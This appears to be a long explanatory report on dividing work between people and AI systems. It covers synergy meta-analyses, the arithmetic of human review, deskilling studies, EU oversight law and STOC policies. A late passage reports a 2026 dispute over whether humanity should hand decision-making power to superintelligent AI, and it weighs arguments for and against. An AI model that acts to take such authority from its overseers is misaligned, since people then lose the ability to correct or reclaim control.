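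### What the pooled experiments found

To see whether pairs usually do better, one has to combine experiments that measured different things, such as minutes, marks or correct diagnoses. Vaccaro and colleagues convert each result to a common unit called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and *g* includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 means pairs average 75.3, which is better than about 70% of the people working alone if the scores follow a bell curve.

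| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair compared with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2024 analysis covered 106 three-arm experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The 2026 analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI system alone. The 0.53 is therefore based on a far wider set of experiments than the −0.35. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.35 loss runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

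Almost no experiments appear in both analyses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Better AI hasn't made synergy the normal result, perhaps because as systems improve, they outperform people on more tasks. In the earlier analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the pair beat both the person and the AI system when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the system when the system was better alone (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of those pairs.

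How people and AI systems share the task may also matter. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better against both standards when the person and the system handled different parts of the work. That supports dividing a contract review by step instead of having the lawyer and the system both judge every clause. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the evidence for a link with synergy was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.031). Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

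The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI system explained its advice made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the system explained its advice, perhaps because language models give better explanations than older software. The 2026 analysis doesn't establish that explanations help a pair do better than the AI system alone.

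AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from screening 15,495 records to extracting the numbers. An agent built on another company's model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were also small. A bigger concern is that the 0.53 may be too high, because small experiments reported larger gains over people alone than big ones did. This can happen when journals reject small experiments with disappointing results.

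Comparing the pair with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to the pair. When a person and a system are about equally good, luck partly decides which scores higher in a given experiment, so the score the pair has to beat tends to be inflated by luck. This could explain some of the pair's loss, but probably not the effect of −0.54 in experiments where the system was ahead.

Results varied widely around these averages, and in both 2026 comparisons about 93% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. A company therefore can't conclude from an average *g* of −0.35 that its own pair will lose, or by how many percentage points, but it has good reason not to assume that the pair will win.

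### When overruling the machine helps

A pair can only beat an AI system by changing some of the system's answers, and those changes have to be right more often than wrong. A person has good reason to change an answer in a "broken leg" case. In Paul Meehl's original example, from the 1950s, a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Such cases are uncommon, and people who look for them can easily mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

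Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this into a condition that anyone can check by counting. The condition, which they call human correction, holds if the AI system is wrong more often than right when the person overrules it. The reverse, algorithmic correction, holds if the person's first answer is wrong more often than right when they give it up for the system's.

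Suppose the pair always gives the shared answer when the person and the system agree. The pair then does better than each member alone exactly when both conditions hold. Human correction is enough by itself if the system is the better of the two, and algorithmic correction is enough if the person is.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows two of the studies.

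| | Knee MRI | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Person rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| Person wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
| Person rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| Person wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| Both wrong at first, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
| Both right at first, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| All decisions, including those where nothing changed | 1,548 | 10,580 |
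| Person alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Pair | 77% | 80% |

In the knee study, the AI system was more accurate than the radiologists, so the pair could beat the system alone only if the radiologists fixed more of its answers than they made wrong. They overruled it rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. Where they had first agreed with the system, they changed 11 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only one wrong answer, a net loss of 10 more. The pair therefore got 46 fewer answers right than the system alone, a drop in accuracy of 3 percentage points.

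In the colorectal study, the doctors were more accurate than the AI, so the harder test was whether the pair could beat the doctors' unaided accuracy of 77%. The pair did much better than the AI alone because the doctors overruled it rightly 954 times and wrongly only 251 times. The pair also beat the unaided doctors, mostly because the doctors gained from the system's advice. They switched to its answer rightly 827 times and wrongly 540 times, a net gain of 287 correct answers. Cases where the doctors and the system had first agreed added another 72, for a total gain of 359, or 3.4 percentage points.

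Those last 72 can't have come from adopting the system's answer, because it matched the doctor's. They may have come from looking at the video a second time, so about a fifth of the doctors' gain might have occurred without any AI system.

The condition largely restates what it means for a pair to get more answers right, so it can't predict synergy before anyone has counted the answers. But it can help diagnose why a pair does worse than its AI system alone, because the counts show whether people are overruling the system too readily or spoiling answers on which the two agreed.

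The pair did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI system was better than the people, who failed to correct its mistakes. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong system discourages people from stepping in, so nobody catches its mistakes.

Their own counts suggest a different problem, which is that people often kept a wrong answer when the system had the right one. In the knee study, the radiologist was right at first and the system wrong in 223 cases, and the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of them. In another 284 cases, the system was right and the radiologist wrong at first, and the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of them, or 84%. In the other three failures, people kept their wrong answers 59% to 66% of the time, compared with only 23% for the doctors in the colorectal study.

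In these four studies, people mostly ignored the system rather than trusting it too much. Ignoring a stronger system does more harm, because there are fewer of its mistakes to correct and more of its right answers to reject. The trap is real, but people can fall into it without becoming passive. Telling participants to be more sceptical of the AI system would probably have made these four results worse.

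Five of the seven studies, including the knee study, used a simulated AI system. Both studies with a real system showed synergy, compared with one of the five with a simulated system, but seven studies are too few to know whether using a real system made the difference. In the smaller of the two studies with a real system, on spinal X-rays, orthopaedists alone were right 79% of the time, the system alone 78% and the pair 88%.

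### What a human check is worth

The same counting shows whether having a person check a system's answers helps. Suppose an AI system labels 10,000 clauses as acceptable or not acceptable and gets 5% wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of its errors but also overturns 3% of its right answers.

- The system makes 500 errors, and the reviewer corrects 200.
- It gets 9,500 right, and the reviewer spoils 285.

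The check therefore leaves 85 fewer correct answers, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. The reviewer wrongly overturns only 3% of right answers, but there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so these mistakes outnumber the corrections.

In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *o* the share of right answers the reviewer overturns, then

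accuracy with the check = (1 − *e*) + *ce* − *o*(1 − *e*)

The check improves accuracy only if *o* is below the break-even rate:

*o* < *ce* / (1 − *e*)

For the reviewer above, that is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 2.1%. In the next table, the reviewer stays the same and only the system changes.

| System's error rate | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Break-even overturning rate |
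|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 85.6% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 91.3% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.15% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 96.4% | 0.4% |

This reviewer improves results when the system is wrong more than about 7% of the time and makes them worse when it is wrong less often. A human check that a company introduced for good reasons can therefore become harmful after a software update that makes the system more accurate, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

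The two medical studies provide real rates for comparison. In both, the break-even rate for overturning the system's right answers was about 16%. The radiologists in the knee study reached the right answer in 66% of the cases the system got wrong, but they did worse than the system alone because they overturned 20% of its right answers. The doctors in the colorectal study caught only 42% of the system's errors, much like the invented reviewer, but they improved on the system because they overturned just 5.5% of its right answers. If those doctors had the same rates with a system that was right 95% of the time, the pair would be right only about 92% of the time.

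People might not keep the same habits as the system improves. If they know it is rarely wrong, they will probably overrule it less. They may also catch fewer of its errors, because they expect none or because they have lost the skill. The formula therefore needs new measurements of both rates whenever the system changes.

Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a bad clause costs far more than rejecting a good one, a check that lowers accuracy may still be worth having. In the 5% example, the reviewer corrects 200 wrong answers and spoils 285 right ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's salary, the check saves money if correcting an error saves more than about 1.4 times what a spoiled answer costs. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer corrects 40 answers and spoils 297, so correcting an error has to save more than about 7.4 times what a spoiled answer costs.

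A company can also let the lawyer overrule the system only by naming a fact it didn't have, such as a promise the supplier made on the phone. This might halve the share of errors caught, from 40% to 20%, and cut the share of right answers overturned from 3% to 0.5%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would rise to about 95.5%, so the check would now improve on the system's 95% alone. These rates are invented too, but a company could measure its own by having the lawyer record a reason for every change.

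### When both make the same mistakes

A reviewer can only correct an error by seeing something the system missed. Suppose a lawyer and an AI system are each right on 80% of clauses. How well they could do together depends on how often both are wrong on the same clause:

share where both are wrong = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the error rate of the lawyer and of the system, 20% each, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *ρ* is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make errors on the same cases.

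| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Best the pair could do by choosing between their answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the lawyer would be right on only 40% of the clauses the system gets wrong, despite being right on 80% overall. If the company assumed that the lawyer would catch 80% of the system's errors, it would badly overestimate the value of the check. Some overlap in their errors is likely, because some clauses are hard and because a language model learns from text that people wrote and may pick up the same misconceptions.

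Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, examined the effect of correlated errors in 4,000 pairings of a person and an AI model that classified the same images. For each pairing, they calculated a threshold for the correlation, above which no way of combining the two answers and confidence levels should beat the better member. Combining the answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2% when the correlation was below the threshold. When it was above, the gain was 0.3%, which could be chance.

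The direction of this result is more useful than the threshold. Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the threshold is an approximation for members who do little better than guessing, so a company shouldn't use it to calculate a limit for a good lawyer and a good system. Their proof also doesn't apply to conversation, because a lawyer and a system that discuss a clause may arrive at an answer neither had at first, while a combining rule can only select from the answers it receives.

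They also found larger gains when the person and the model differed more in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The average gain was 2.1% for pairings with the smallest differences and 5.8% for those with the largest. A system whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong may therefore be a better partner than a slightly more accurate one that is equally confident about everything.

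### Why no rule is safe without a joint record

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no sensible rule for combining the pair's judgments, such as following whichever member is more confident, is safe in general. Adopting such a rule is therefore no substitute for testing.

"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" examines fixed rules for turning the members' probabilities into a decision on a yes-or-no question. It assumes that each member is well calibrated, meaning that when a member says 90%, the answer is yes in 90% of those cases. Any rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same member will do worse than both members in some situations.

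In an invented example of how this can happen, the lawyer and the system each estimate the probability that each of 45 clauses is acceptable.

| Number of clauses | Lawyer's estimate | System's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | 90% | Acceptable |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | Not acceptable |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | Not acceptable |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | Acceptable |

The lawyer and the system are both perfectly calibrated. The lawyer gives 40 clauses a 90% chance of being acceptable, and 36 of them are. The lawyer gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them is. The same is true of the system. Each is right on 40 of the 45 clauses if it accepts only those it rates above 50%.

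When they disagree, the lawyer's 90% is a more confident estimate than the system's 20%, so following the more confident member means accepting the clause. That is wrong all eight times, and the pair gets only 36 right. Averaging the two estimates gives 55%, which leads to the same eight mistakes. The lawyer's 90% is reliable across all clauses taken together, but not on the eight where the system's estimate is 20%.

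Rejecting a clause whenever either the lawyer or the system doubts it would get 44 right. Knowing that requires a record of how both judged the same clauses, with the correct answers, rather than a separate record for each. A deferral rule needs the same joint record to send the right cases to the right member of the pair.

The theorem leaves one exception. It is always safe to follow a well-calibrated member who is completely certain, because no further information could change that answer. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one member make the decisions and the other overrule only obvious mistakes. This is close to the restricted check described above, and it suits broken-leg cases. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so the company would still have to check how often the lawyer's "obvious" corrections are right.

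The result shows only that each combining rule fails in some possible situation, which a given office may never meet. It also covers only rules that use nothing but the members' probabilities. Campagner and colleagues point out that a person who looks at the case itself can use information that no such rule uses. A lawyer, for example, may remember what the supplier promised.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

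Hurricane forecasting allows a rare comparison outside the laboratory, because forecasters publish their predictions in advance and can soon check them against what happened. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center combine several computer models, some based on physics and some on AI, and then decide on an official forecast, so that forecast is the joint work of people and machines. Google DeepMind's AI model, which the center began using in 2025, also produces its own forecasts.

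Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that as of 6 September 2026 the model alone had beaten the official forecasts of storm tracks by as much as 30% five days ahead. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecast, but the best strength predictions came from an older program that blends several models and corrects their biases.

Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, followed a similar pattern. The AI model predicted from the start that the storm would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first had it heading for Louisiana. But Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the official blend predicted the storm's strength better. It would make sense to rely more on the AI model for the track than for the strength, which is another reason to test a pair on each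 part of a job separately.

One season is limited evidence. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes below-normal activity in the Atlantic and above-average activity in the Pacific, and the Atlantic's first hurricane didn't form until October. The September figures therefore come mostly from the Pacific and from weaker Atlantic storms. But the model also beat the official track forecasts at most time ranges in 2025, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

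There is no person-alone arm, since nobody forecasts hurricanes without computer models any more. The forecasters also aim for consistency as well as small errors, because a model can move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. Forecasters wait to see whether a shift lasts before they follow it. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its predicted path at first shifted far more than the official forecast.

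By track error alone, then, the pair does worse than the AI model. The forecasters could reply that track error is the wrong test, but that reply needs testing too. A simple program could smooth out many of the jumps by averaging the model's last few forecasts, without a forecaster. If the official forecast is neither more accurate nor steadier than the smoothed one, continuity isn't a good reason to have people adjust the track. They would still have the job of explaining what the storm will do to the places in its way. Meszaros quotes the center's director as saying that this is what the public most needs, and track error doesn't measure it.

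## Skills to keep with people even when the machine is better

Even if a machine is better at a skill, people have reason to keep practising it so they can catch the machine's mistakes, and to keep making the decisions they must answer for. If an AI model predicts hurricane tracks better than forecasters do, the National Hurricane Center could publish the model's track and give the forecasters other work. After a few seasons, though, the forecasters might no longer recognise a track that makes no sense, and the center would still be relying on them to do so. Somebody also has to decide how much danger justifies an evacuation, and answer for that decision if it turns out to be wrong.

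### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the practice problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the computer that runs the process and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal work. Diagnosing the fault also gets harder, because people recall knowledge best when they use it often. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator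 responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring the machine is no easier, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing the values. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no better standard to check them against. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

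Under the company's plan for its supplier contracts, the lawyer reads only the clauses that refer to other documents. These are the hard clauses, and the lawyer will stay in practice on them. The bigger problem is the lawyer's successor, who will never have read the easy clauses on which the first lawyer learned. Bainbridge reported the same worry about automated plants, which relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand.

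Some of her argument applies only when people must act within seconds, and a lawyer can usually take a day to reread a file. Skills also don't seem to fade equally. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that pilots largely kept their ability to fly by hand but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The skills that got worse are closer to what a company needs from a lawyer.

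### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark likely adenomas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then, as part of a trial, used it on some days and not on others.

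The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

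The drop may have other causes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study has no data on how long they spent looking. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

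Margondai and colleagues mention another objection, that two related measures didn't fall significantly. I find this only half convincing. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as in the main result. The study was too small to rule out chance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063).

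The hardest result to explain is that on days with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Perhaps the software only partly made up for lost skill, or perhaps something else, such as the workload, lowered detection on all days. We can't tell which from this study because it had no comparison centres that never used the software. Budzyń and colleagues discuss many of these problems and call for randomised trials.

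Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
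|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. The gain that remained afterward disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the procedures, since some did very few in the last phase. So the software neither taught them much nor detectably harmed them. The result for the experienced doctors is reassuring but not conclusive, because its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points.

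*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a single centre that had detection software in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over time.

Together, the colonoscopy studies make deskilling a reasonable concern but don't establish that it happens. They also mostly involve doctors who could do the job before the software arrived.

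### People who never learn the skill

Students and new employees may never acquire a skill if an AI system always does the work for them. The evidence here is stronger because it includes randomised experiments. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that gave hints instead of solutions.

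According to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), the ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the textbook group in an exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and those students did not do detectably worse in the exam. Practice scores with AI were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned.

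*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among professionals. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers had to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz about reading, debugging and understanding the code. The group without AI ran into more errors, which The Decoder says apparently helped them grasp the main ideas. The research came from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result because it sells AI coding assistants.

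Fan also reviews experiments by Liu and colleagues, Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar and colleagues. Their results range from clear harm to clear benefit.

| Experiment | People | What the AI system did | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 in three groups | Answered freely | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same experiment | Gave hints | No detectable loss |
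| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Helped with coding | 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Gave solutions or hints on request | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Barcaui | 120 | Answered freely during study | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Explained ideas or wrote text on request | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 | Assessed and guided people's own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

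The pattern suggests that people learn more when they do the thinking with an AI system's help than when the system does it for them. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who asked the assistant about concepts scored at least 65% on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Fan notes that no experiment in the review randomly assigned whether the person or the AI system did the thinking. The closest is Bastani and colleagues', which randomly assigned the kind of chatbot.

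Calculators are the usual counterexample. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. But they also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. One difference may be that a student with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can do that step too. Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far, but the Turkish results fit it fairly well.

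People may not notice that they are learning less. Trifonov and Levit cite two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants in total, in which people answered more accurately with AI help but greatly overestimated how well they had done. So a company can't find out whether its staff are losing skills just by asking them.

### Counting skill as one of the results

Most methods for dividing work judge a division by its output, such as how many clauses the lawyer and the AI system get right. Under what Trifonov and Levit call developmental function allocation, the abilities that people gain or keep count as a result too. They proposed the idea in October 2026 and suggest asking three things about any division:

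1. Which ability is the person supposed to develop or keep?
2. Who or what does the reasoning that this ability consists of?
3. What can the person do when similar help isn't available?

Which skills to keep depends on the person as well as the task. An AI system that drafts a liability clause saves typing for a lawyer who has written hundreds, but it may take away the exercise that would have taught a trainee to write one. Trifonov and Levit give the example of an AI system that produces a fix to restore service after a software failure. The skill to protect is diagnosing the failure, and an engineer who only installs the fix gets no practice at that.

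They don't think people should do work by hand for its own sake, and people may lose nothing that matters by handing over transcription or routine calculation. Bainbridge's discussion of failures suggests a way for a company to tell which skills do matter. If people can shut a process down cheaply and safely, they can wait for a repair. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so somebody on board must be able to fly it. The company can survive a day without its AI system for contracts, so its staff don't need to match the system's speed. But someone must be able to tell when the system has begun to misread clauses, because that failure wouldn't stop the work or set off an alarm.

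The effects can also build up across a profession. Trifonov and Levit compare expertise to a stock that grows with practice and shrinks when skills go unused or people leave. Each law firm might sensibly give routine clauses to an AI system, expecting to hire experienced lawyers from elsewhere, until no firm is training new ones. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured such a stock. Their main prediction, which is easier to test, is that people who already know the basics will do better later if they attempt the crucial step before seeing the AI system's version. They expect little or no benefit for people who lack the basics or have already mastered the step.

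### Ways to keep people in practice

The oldest remedy is to have people do the work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't acceptable. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended using it to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend planned "AI-off" periods for doctors. They also recommend that hospitals record results with and without AI separately, so that good results with the software don't mask a fall in unaided skill.

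But the Polish centres were already doing something like this. Their software was off on some days, and after it was introduced, doctors still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. One reason might be that doctors usually don't find out when they miss a growth, so they can't learn from the mistake.

Another remedy is for people to answer before seeing the AI system's answer. This keeps them doing the reasoning, and each disagreement gives them something to learn from. But it takes as much of their time as working alone, and it may make the pair less accurate, because people can be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. The radiologists in the knee study answered first and kept most of their wrong answers when the system was right. A company could avoid this by using the method only for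 training and letting the system's answer stand unless a senior lawyer disagrees.

Feedback tells people whether they or the system were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When the AI system explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the pair did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though chance could explain that gain. No experiment randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. The studies also measured how well people worked with AI, not how well they worked without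 it.

Hints are easier to introduce, because the company only has to change how the AI system responds. They worked for the Turkish students, but a system can withhold too much help. Fan describes an experiment with 329 students in which the odds of revising were about three times as high with direct suggestions as with questions that only prompted reflection. A trainee who has never seen a reporting clause probably needs an explanation before a question.

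For contracts, a company could combine several of these remedies by using old clauses for which senior lawyers have agreed on the right answers. A junior lawyer judges a clause, then sees the AI system's answer, then the correct one. Twenty clauses a year at 15 minutes each would take five hours, less than a fifth of the 28 hours that the division of work saves. The junior's answers don't go to a supplier, so mistakes do no harm, and the junior doesn't have to wait three years for a dispute to find out who was right. Nobody knows whether twenty clauses are enough, so the company would have to track the answers the junior gives before seeing the AI system's. It would also have to add new clauses when the law changes.

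### Who sets the goals and answers for the result

If an AI system never made a mistake or broke down, the company would no longer need its lawyer as a backup, but its directors would still have to decide what counts as a good contract and whether saving money matters more than reliable deliveries to hospitals. If a delivery failed, the hospitals would want to hold someone responsible who could explain the decision, pay compensation or lose their job. Being accurate would not make the AI system accountable in these ways.

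This reason covers fewer skills than it may seem to. Directors already answer for contracts they didn't draft, so they can answer for ones that an AI system drafted. But they give up some authority if they let the system choose the goals, set the standard for success, or decide whether to accept the result.

European law requires part of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

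The duties apply to uses such as ranking job applicants, but not normally to a system that checks supplier contracts. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check which date applies to its system.

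Article 14 makes sure that a person can overrule the system, but that doesn't necessarily make the results better. As the arithmetic of human checks showed, a reviewer who overturns too many right answers can make an accurate system worse. A company may still owe a job applicant a human decision, but it shouldn't assume that the decision will be more accurate.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about a much larger transfer of authority. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both supported keeping humans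 in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected Axios's account. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek (November 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI system governing society differs from one doing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

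None of the three executives argued for giving up human control, so the open disagreement was narrower than the headline suggests. Employees whom Axios did not name held the view that people should often hand over decisions. The argument for doing so is that if a system really does make better decisions, insisting on human ones would mean losing lives or money. The argument against is that people have a claim to govern themselves even when they do it badly, and that they may be unable to take power back from a system that turns out to have the wrong goals.

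Amodei's distinction between goals and tasks is useful for dividing work, but it is hard to apply when a task includes decisions about goals. A self-driving car can make life-critical decisions, such as when to brake, while the passenger chooses the destination. But an AI system asked to allocate a hospital's intensive-care beds has to weigh a young patient against one who has waited longer. Unless the hospital sets those priorities first, it has also handed over a decision about goals.

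### Authority without understanding

A serious objection to keeping authority with people in this way is that they may not be competent to use it. If the lawyer can't tell a good clause from a bad one, the lawyer's approval is a formality and the AI system is in effect deciding. Trifonov and Levit similarly write that "formal authority does not establish competence". The objection gets stronger as systems improve, because their work becomes harder to judge and people get less practice at judging it.

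Theoretical computer science has already had to deal with this. AI systems can now prove important theorems, and the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in the field, say that AI has made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026) sets out experimental rules in response. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers, the submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two conferences.

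The rules require somebody to understand the proof and put their name to it, whoever or whatever produced it. Catching mistakes can't be the only reason for this requirement, since a program can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language even if nobody understands it. As Trifonov and Levit put it, "A verified product is not a verified learner." People still have to judge whether the theorem matters, teach it, and see what to try next.

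A video is weak evidence of understanding, though, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. It is harder to prepare for unexpected questions, such as why the proof fails if one assumption changes. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, November 2026) describes a similar proposal from a group of researchers, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them. This is practical for a few job candidates but not for 1,665 papers.

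The objection holds for some kinds of authority but not others. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still decide whether to have an operation, because the decision depends on the patient's values and on advice the patient can check with another doctor. Similarly, directors can set goals for a contract they couldn't have written. They can get a second opinion from another lawyer or a different AI system, and later see whether the deliveries arrived. But a lawyer whose job is to approve individual clauses can't do that job without being able to judge them.

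A company can find out which situation it is in by giving the lawyer a set of clauses that includes some known mistakes, along with the system's confident explanations. This test should be separate from real work, since Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures on the job would teach operators not to trust it. If the lawyer misses most of the mistakes, keeping the lawyer's signature on the form would only determine who gets blamed. The company can instead train the lawyer, find another way to check the clauses, or accept that the system is making the decision and limit which contracts it may handle.

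## Tracking how the split moves over time

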